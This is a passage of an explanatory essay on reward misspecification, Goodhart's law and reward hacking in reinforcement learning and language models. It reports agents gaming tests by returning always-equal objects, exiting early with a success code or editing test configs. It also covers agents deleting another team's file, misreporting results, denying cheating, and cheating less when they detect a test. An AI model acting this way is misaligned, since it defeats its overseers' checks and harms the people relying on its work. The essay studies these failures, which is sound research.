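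Silver and colleagues also expect many different rewards to produce much the same abilities. If they are right, an agent's competence is no evidence that its reward was the right one. In one of their examples, an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn about tides and tools and even start a company, all to collect more pebbles.

Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and aversion to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that a single number is the wrong basis for both natural and artificial intelligence. They argued that weighted sums miss some of the best compromises, as in the landlord's case. A scalar reward can represent aversion to risk if it can depend on the running total, but Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that in general it cannot do so otherwise.

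The biological part of the reply is weaker. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an animal's drives can't share one signal, because the animal must respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours, and because food is worth more to it when it is hungry. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) also criticize scalar reward in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, but they concede that having many drives doesn't rule it out. A fixed function can combine the drives into one number, and the state can include how hungry the animal is. For example, the simulated agents of Singh and colleagues learned to balance food and water from a single table of four rewards.

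Hamidi and Deacon attribute the difficulty to survival limits. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death below a limit has the same kind of goal as the courier firm, and its preferences violate independence in the same way. An ordinary reward can still penalize the animal for overheating, because its actual temperature, unlike its probability of dying, is part of its state. Hamidi and Deacon also argue that completeness fails because evolution doesn't rank grass against grasshoppers. That seems right about evolution, but an individual grasshopper may still be able to rank its own options.

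A vector of rewards, with one number for each objective, can express more than a single number. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that some vector of Markov rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies, including sets that no scalar reward can. For the tulips, one reward could count red bulbs and the other white ones, and the owner would accept any policy that averages at least half a bulb of each colour per visit. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra power always requires violating at least one of the axioms, so someone who regards the axioms as part of rationality will not count it as a gain.

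Some critics would give up rewards altogether, whether scalar or vector. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues for eliminating the reward function, on the grounds that maximizing reward makes an agent's plans hard to interpret and restricts the solutions it can find. These objections are about planning and would apply even if one number could express every goal.

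### How much of the problem is the single number

Skalse and Abate leave open how much is lost when designers use a scalar to approximate a goal it can't express, so the share of misspecification caused by using a scalar is unknown. The examples suggest that it is small, because a single number could have expressed the goal in each failure described so far. The maze robot that never hurried needed a reward of −1 per step. The true reward for the leap-year repair is 1 or 0, but no one can check every pair of dates to determine it. Reporting the ten test results as a vector of ten numbers wouldn't help, because the lookup table would score 1 on all ten.

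When a reward seems to fail because it is a single number, the real problem can be the formula used to calculate it. OpenAI's example grader added its marks for the verdict and the explanation, so an answer with the wrong verdict could still earn half the score. If the designers multiplied the two marks instead, that answer would earn nothing, and the reward would still be one number. They could do this because the grader scores the whole answer at once.

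The scalar form itself rules out a narrower group of goals. Limits on averages and special concern for the worst-off need separate rewards and a rule for combining them, and goals that depend on what is possible also need a model of the environment. If two values are incomparable, a vector reward can keep them separate, but someone still has to choose the rule by which the agent acts.

People can misspecify a vector of rewards just as they can a single one. A gardening robot that tosses a coin for every bulb averages half a red and half a white per visit, which meets both of the owner's targets, but both beds come out mixed. Miura's theorem covers only robots that don't toss coins. Vamplew and colleagues don't expect people to specify rewards correctly, "especially not in one go", but they think separate rewards let people find out which objective an agent sacrificed and change the trade-off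 afterwards. That makes mistakes easier to correct, provided the neglected objective was already among the rewards.

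## Why an approximate reward can fail when it is maximized

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a video game in which players race motorboats around a course. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for making progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets and circled it, timing its laps to hit each target just as it reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

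Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, which makes learning easier by rewarding steps towards the result. A shaping reward can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based, meaning that each reward equals the change in a number assigned to the agent's situation. If the boat had earned a point for every metre it moved towards the finish and lost one for every metre it moved away, a full circle would have earned nothing. Instead, the boat could keep earning points by circling, because the targets gave points again each time they reappeared.

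People who race normally also hit targets, so a high score probably went with good racing among ordinary ways of playing. The score failed as a proxy for good racing when an agent searched for any way to maximize it.

### Proxies that are always safe to increase

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what a proxy would have to be like for this never to happen. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the proxy, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the true reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

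$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable. This definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy may give the same return to policies whose true returns differ. Two kinds of proxy are always unhackable but of little use. One ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, so to write it the designers would already have to have solved the problem of specifying the reward. The other gives every policy the same return, so the agent learns nothing from it.

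Skalse and colleagues illustrate the cases in between with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the designers reward the attic and bedroom but forget the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable, because any change of plan that raises it leaves at least as many rooms clean. If they reward only the attic, the robot can switch from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic alone, which raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. Roughly, the designers can omit details as long as those details together matter no more than any single detail they include.

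This works only if the robot follows a fixed plan. Suppose it can choose at random what to clean, and the designers forgot to include only the kitchen in the proxy reward. One policy always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine days in ten, for an average proxy reward of 0.9 and an average true reward of 1.9. Switching to cleaning just the attic every day raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1, so the proxy that was safe for fixed plans is now hackable.

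### Why randomness leaves almost no safe proxy

The reason is clearest in terms of how often a policy does each thing. The occupancy measure of a policy, which Skalse and colleagues call its visit counts, lists for every state $s$ and action $a$ how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

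The expected return is then

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

The return is like the total on a shopping bill, where the policy determines the quantities and the reward function sets the prices. The total is linear in the quantities, so if one policy's quantities are the average of two others', its return is the average of theirs. Because policies can randomize, the possible lists of quantities fill a solid region. Its corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

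Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between three actions in a single state, with these rewards:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The proxy and true reward functions both rank action A above B and B above C. An agent that always chooses B gets an average proxy reward of 1 and an average true reward of 2. If it switches to choosing A half the time and C half the time, both averages become 1.5. The proxy reward rises while the true reward falls, so the pair is hackable even though both functions rank the actions in the same order.

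Skalse and colleagues' simplest proof generalizes this example. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant over all policies. Then some policy is best on both (here, always A) and some policy is worst on both (always C). An agent can toss a biased coin at the start to choose between these two policies, and by changing the bias it can reach every return in between. A coin with a 2/3 chance of A matches always B's true reward of 2, while a coin with a 1/3 chance of A matches its proxy reward of 1. Any coin between these two, such as a fair one, has a higher proxy reward than always B and a lower true reward. An unhackable pair does not allow this, so the two matching coins must be the same for every policy, which means the two reward functions rank all policies identically.

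That proof needs an agent that remembers how the coin landed. For policies that depend only on the current state, Skalse and colleagues use the solid region instead. If two linear functions don't rise in exactly the same direction, then from any point inside the region, some small move raises one and lowers the other. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means a set with some volume. On such a set, two unhackable reward functions must rank all policies identically, unless one of them is constant. The theorem applies to the set of all stochastic policies. It also applies to the set of policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best and to the set of almost deterministic policies, so considering only those policies does not avoid the result.

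The theorem does not allow for small errors. If A and C have proxy rewards of 3 and 0, only a proxy reward of exactly 2 for B is unhackable. If B's proxy reward is 1.9 instead, switching from always choosing B to choosing A 65% of the time and C otherwise raises the average proxy reward from 1.9 to 1.95 but lowers the average true reward from 2 to 1.95. In this case, though, no switch that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward by more than 0.1.

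Finite sets of policies are an exception. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two policies in the set have different visit counts, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. They construct the proxy by gradually changing the true reward and stopping when two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. For example, if the agent has to pick one of the three actions and always take it, lowering B's reward from 2 to 0 makes B tie with C without reversing the order of any pair.

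All the deterministic policies in a finite environment form such a set, but they give designers little freedom. In one environment with two states and two actions, reward functions can produce 12 rankings of the four deterministic policies. In each ranking, designers can make only one pair of policies tie without making the reward constant. Most learning agents also randomize to explore, and language models usually sample their words at random, so the exception rarely applies to them.

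### When the damage is large

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which maximizing an incomplete proxy leads to arbitrarily bad outcomes. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The proxy depends on only some of these attributes. The attributes compete for limited resources, and a robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

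"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the site starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. As the proxy increases, the site might reach 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. When the proxy is at its maximum, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1, diversity and well-being are zero, and the total is only 14.1.

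The loss stops there because pushing diversity below zero would free no more attention. If lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources, there may be no such limit. Suppose a site trades clicks $x$ against well-being $y$ with $x + y \le 10$, well-being can be negative, and the true value is $2 - 2^{-x} - 2^{-y}$, so that each further unit of either is worth less than the last. A proxy that counts only clicks leads down this table:

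| Clicks | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 15 | −5 | −30 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,022 |

The general condition is that, for every level of true value, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Here, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough, this condition holds if and only if maximizing every incomplete proxy eventually drives the true value below any given level. Diminishing returns, as in the table, are one way to meet the condition.

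The harm therefore depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In CoastRunners, the worst the agent could do was fail to finish the race. The omitted attributes can fall further when a system affects people's health or a power grid.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two ways to avoid this failure. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute as it was, and the proxy values the rest correctly, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the robot would have to protect attributes that nobody has listed. People could instead keep replacing the proxy with one based on whatever currently matters most. This is guaranteed to help only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy. If the robot might waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

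Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a proxy has to convey about the true reward before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot that moves its joints at random falls over and does little harm. A very capable robot that maximizes a random reward function may rearrange the world to suit it. Marklund and colleagues count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between the results of the two. They prove that staying above it requires

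$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{KL}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left side is how many bits of information the proxy $\hat r$ carries about the true reward $r^*$. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about outcome $o$ if it tried. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes a reward function that carries no information about it. The divergence compares two biased coins, and it grows as the safety threshold rises above what an arbitrary goal would achieve. Roughly, the designer has to identify a safe outcome, and then many more in case the earlier ones turn out to be unreachable.

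With a threshold of 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ equal to 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome can be attained with probability above one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than a typical photograph file. The requirement becomes impractical only with much more extreme inputs. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that it would take terabytes to specify each of millions or billions of outcomes.

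The theorem also assumes that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. This is a strong assumption because people's preferences have many regularities, and training a reward model relies on them. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of bits can stay just as large, since if one outcome is out of reach, similar ones probably are too. The result is therefore a warning about agents with very wide reach and proxies that generalize poorly, and it doesn't establish whether any actual system fits that description.

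They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers can convey, there is some proxy that, if optimized by a suitably limited amount, does better than acting with no information.

### Goodhart's law and the point where a proxy turns

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in the 1970s. It is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) treat the law as the claim that as an agent optimizes a proxy reward harder, the true reward first rises and then falls.

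One explanation for the curve is the shape of the region of possible occupancy measures. Suppose actions A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 0, and proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0. The agent starts by choosing each action a third of the time, and always changes its policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Proxy | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
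| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C reaches zero | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

At first the agent mostly learns to avoid C, which is worst on both rewards. Once it has stopped choosing C, it has reached the edge of the region and can't continue in the same direction. It can then raise the proxy only by replacing B with A, which lowers the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two reward functions as the angle between their directions of steepest increase. Here that angle is about 38°. If the angle is below 90° and the agent starts inside the region, the first stretch of its path always raises the true reward. Each time the path meets a boundary and bends, the new direction may lower the true reward, though this is less likely when the angle is small.

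"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tested random pairs of reward functions in grids, trees and other small simulated environments. One function in each pair was the true reward, and blends of the two served as proxies. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as the agent was optimized more strongly for the proxy. This doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail, because the proxies people design are not random blends, but it shows that the pattern can occur without an unusual environment or a clever agent.

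The geometry also yields a rule for when to stop. If the designers know that the angle is at most $\theta$, they can stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert$$

The left side is the gain in the proxy $R_1$ per unit of movement through the region, and $\lVert M R_1 \rVert$ on the right is the largest such gain in any direction. In the example, a bound of 40° means the agent stops when its rate of gain falls below 64% of this maximum. The rate is 100% of the maximum on the first stretch and about 33% on the second, so the agent stops at the bend and keeps a true reward of 2.4.

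Stopping early can lose reward. If the proxy had been exactly right, the same rule would have left the agent with 2.6 instead of 3. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Designers also rarely know the angle, and if their bound on it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Overoptimization in language models

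Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a language model is optimized against an approximate one. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold score, as the true reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used the labels to train and check smaller reward models. They then optimized a language model against a smaller reward model and scored the results with the large one.

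They optimized by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In both cases they measured how far the model had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. These formulas fitted the gold score, counted from zero at the start:

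$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ determines the early gains and $\beta$ the later decline. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score for best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25, when $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a higher proxy score but a gold score of only 1.16. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held when they tested it on 60,000.

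Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked higher. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

To explain the two constants, Gao and colleagues used a classification of Goodhart effects that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018:

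| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy contains noise, and choosing high scores partly means choosing lucky ones | A mediocre answer gets a high mark by chance |
| Extremal | The proxy tracks the true reward in familiar cases but not in extreme ones | Longer answers are better up to a point, and the model goes far past it |
| Causal | Something goes with quality but does not produce it | Informative answers tend to be long, so the model pads its answers |
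| Adversarial | The agent deliberately manipulates the proxy | An agent works out what fools its grader and writes that |

With noise alone, the true reward still rises with the proxy, but more slowly. If the noise is independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores 4 above average on the proxy is on average 2 above average in true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute part of the shortfall in $\alpha$ to noise, and the eventual decline mainly to extreme cases. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial manipulation and warned that the formulas might fail for models capable of it.

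*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement learning formula to them. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback delays the decline, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the gains shrink with each round. Gao and colleagues had predicted similarly shrinking gains. Under their assumptions, splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty.

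Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the pattern with a newer kind of grader, a language model that marks each answer against a list of criteria. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on medical questions with a weaker judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score on the same answers kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

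A constant difference in strictness would lower one judge's scores throughout, but it can't make them fall while the other judge's scores rise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors could still grow as the answers change, so they also examined the answers, which had become less varied and more like templates. Some criteria were generic, such as "well-organized", which a model can satisfy on every question by opening with a tidy bulleted summary. Scoring a random subset of the criteria at each step reduced but did not eliminate the later decline.

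How far designers can safely optimize also depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the divergence from the starting model, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The model treats answers as independent draws from a bell curve, so the best of $N$ answers improves only as the square root of $\log N$. $M$ comparisons can provide information about at most $2M$ answers. With $p = 1$ and no limit on $K$, the ceiling is about 3.8$\sigma$ for 600 comparisons and 5.2$\sigma$ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by little more than a third. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm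 in the formula, further optimization can't raise the ceiling and may exploit the proxy's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the peak true reward closely, and far better than $M$ or its square root. For their smallest proxy, though, $\log M$ itself fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for this exact formula.

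The true reward often rises and then falls as a model optimizes a proxy, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that found four possible patterns when a model optimizes by sampling: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. A proxy that is too high by the same amount for every answer does no harm, because the same answers score highest under the proxy and the true reward.

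### Whether the theorem is too strict

One objection to the unhackability theorem is that a proxy may be hackable in principle and still be good enough over the policies that training reaches. Skalse and colleagues partly agree, calling their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy. It also counts a reward as hackable however small the resulting loss in true reward.

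The three-action example supports the objection. The true rewards are 3, 2 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 3, 1 and 0. This pair is hackable, but an agent that fully optimizes the proxy always chooses A, which also has the highest true reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) takes this into account by defining reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as a model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy leaves the agent with less true reward than the base policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. In the example, if the base policy chooses A, B and C equally often, the correlation is 0.93. Optimizing the proxy raises the true reward from 1.67 to 3, so no hacking occurs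 under the 2024 definition.

But a high correlation under the base policy is weak protection if some rare action has a very high proxy reward. Add an action D, with a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −10, which the base policy chooses once in 10,000 times. The correlation barely changes, from 0.93 to 0.92. If the agent draws $n$ actions from the base policy and takes the one with the highest proxy reward, the averages are:

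| $n$ | Chance of taking D | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| 100 | 1% | 3.07 | 2.87 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.67 | 1.76 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 7.42 | −5.22 |

The same proxy is good enough for an agent that considers ten actions but disastrous for one that considers ten thousand. Someone who had tested it only up to $n = 10$ would have seen the proxy and true rewards rise together. Whether a proxy is good enough depends on how hard the agent optimizes, which is why many remedies limit optimization, for example by penalizing distance from the base policy.

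The objection is therefore right that the theorem can't predict failure in any particular case. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, and they wrote in 2022 that developers could usually avoid it with some care. But they also note that better optimization can suddenly produce new kinds of behaviour. In Half-Cheetah, a standard simulation in which a two-legged figure learns to run, a stronger method produced cartwheeling, which scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. Tests of the earlier runners would not have shown how the reward scored cartwheels.

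## How current language models exploit their rewards

A coding agent has more ways to exploit its reward than the boat in CoastRunners had, because it can often change files on the computer that marks its work. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute) describes hacks that make a failing program pass its tests. The program can return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. It can exit early with the code that signals success, before any test has checked it. Or the agent can edit a configuration file so that the testing tool reports every test as passed. On the leap-year task, each of these hacks would earn a reward of 1 even if the program didn't count any days.

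A language model's training data probably includes a lot of text about testing tools, so the model doesn't have to find such hacks by chance, the way the boat found its lagoon. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour and argues that models trained on internet-scale data can make the old failures worse.

Training favours a hack most strongly when honest attempts rarely succeed. Suppose 64 attempts at a hard problem include one hack, which passes, and 63 honest attempts, of which 3 pass. The average reward is 4/64, or about 0.06. The hack scores 0.94 above that, while the honest attempts on average score slightly below it. On an easy problem, where 60 of the 63 honest attempts pass, the hack scores only 0.05 above average, so training reinforces it about one-twentieth as strongly. This fits the finding by Golechha and colleagues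 that their models learned to hack more consistently after a switch to problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, solved only about 5% of the time.

### How often agents cheat now

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public set of tests on 1 December 2026. One of them, in the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

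Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts an agent as cheating if it interferes with whatever scores its work, meets a goal by means that defeat the goal's purpose, or does something that is off limits. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a build cache, a store of finished software components that several teams share. One agent freed up space by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The other team's work was like the attributes that the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model sacrifices because the proxy doesn't count them.

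These are some of the rates:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

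The four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, fell between 16.6% and 44.1%. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models is uncertain, but the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large to be due to chance.

An average over 25 scenarios also hides where the cheating happens. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The difference matters a lot to someone who plans to use the model for work like that one scenario. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps readers tell the two apart. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

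Other tests have found far more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks that each required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden string called a flag. He audited all 1,518 runs for the security company Dreadnode. With an ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, and only one model never cheated. Models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the flag from the test's own files. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% when counting just the passes without cheating. Earlier audits of similar tasks had found much less cheating. One by the US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of logs.

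*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. Most of the models would not admit it when asked, so asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor way to find out.

The tasks probably explain part of the gap between these results and Gray Swan's. Breaking into systems is hard, published solutions are easy to find online, and a task about getting around security may make getting around the test seem acceptable. The models and the definitions of cheating also differ. None of the figures is a fixed property of a model that would hold on any other task.

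User reports can't establish a general rate of reward hacking either. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, mostly from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many sessions passed without incident, but they suggest that reward hacking also happens outside evaluations.

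### When the agent knows it is in a test

A honeypot is a test environment with a deliberate, tempting shortcut. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, published in November 2026, the pseudonymous researcher peralice reported the effect of adding a line to the start of one honeypot's prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 seemed to be the first model whose cheating depended on whether the prompt mentioned a test, an ability peralice had written about models lacking just days earlier.

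The post was originally titled "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice later changed the title, unsure that it was true, and called the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. Because such runs are expensive, the experiment used only one added line, chosen because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work. That line is unlike anything in a normal prompt. A model might cheat less because it expects someone to check, or because it takes a line about measuring behaviour as a hint that the user cares how it behaves, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

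peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a whole set of honeypots that the research group Goodhart Labs is building. It cheated in about 10% of runs on average and almost never in most environments, while Opus 5.5, the next best, cheated in about 30%. On Gray Swan's test the two models had the same rate.

Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. The descriptions seemed fine at first, so peralice initially thought the automatic grader had wrongly flagged honest runs. On a separate coding task that wasn't a honeypot but had real flaws in its scoring, Fable 5.2 moved work outside the part of the program that the test timed and tuned its solution to the test data. peralice had the impression that the model exploits weak graders and overstates its results about as often as Opus 5.5 does. If so, Fable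 5.2 changed most in how it behaves in obvious honeypots.

A low cheating rate on a test can mean that a model seldom cheats or that it recognizes the test. Suppose a model cheats on 34% of the tasks it classifies as real and 7% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, its measured rate is 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34% = 9.7%. A model that cheats 9.7% of the time everywhere would get the same result, though it would be much safer to use. Keeping the test items private, as Gray Swan does, stops a model from memorizing them but doesn't stop it from detecting that a task looks artificial.

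High cheating rates are easier to interpret than low ones, because a model that cheats in half its runs has shown that it will cheat, whatever it believed about the situation. The honeypot result doesn't establish that Gray Swan's 4.1% for Fable 5.2 is too low, since nobody has measured how many of Gray Swan's scenarios the model recognizes as tests. It is more informative to measure how much the cheating rate changes when only the model's belief about being tested changes. In this honeypot, the rate changed by 27 percentage points for Fable 5.2 and 4 for Fable 5.1.

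Developers rarely publish such a figure. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, a sister model of Fable 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, on transcripts from automated audits. It found that in 43% of these transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the report gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

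### What a model learns along with a hack

Exiting before the tests run is a small offence, but it would matter more if learning it also made a model worse in other ways. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in situations the training never covered.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking leads to broader misalignment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They began with a model trained only to predict text and taught it about the three testing hacks, either by continuing its training on synthetic documents that described them, such as invented blog posts and news articles, or by describing them in the prompt. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training, chosen because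 the hacks worked on them. Finally, they ran six evaluations of misaligned behaviour, including whether the model would disrupt a system that monitors it or frame a colleague.

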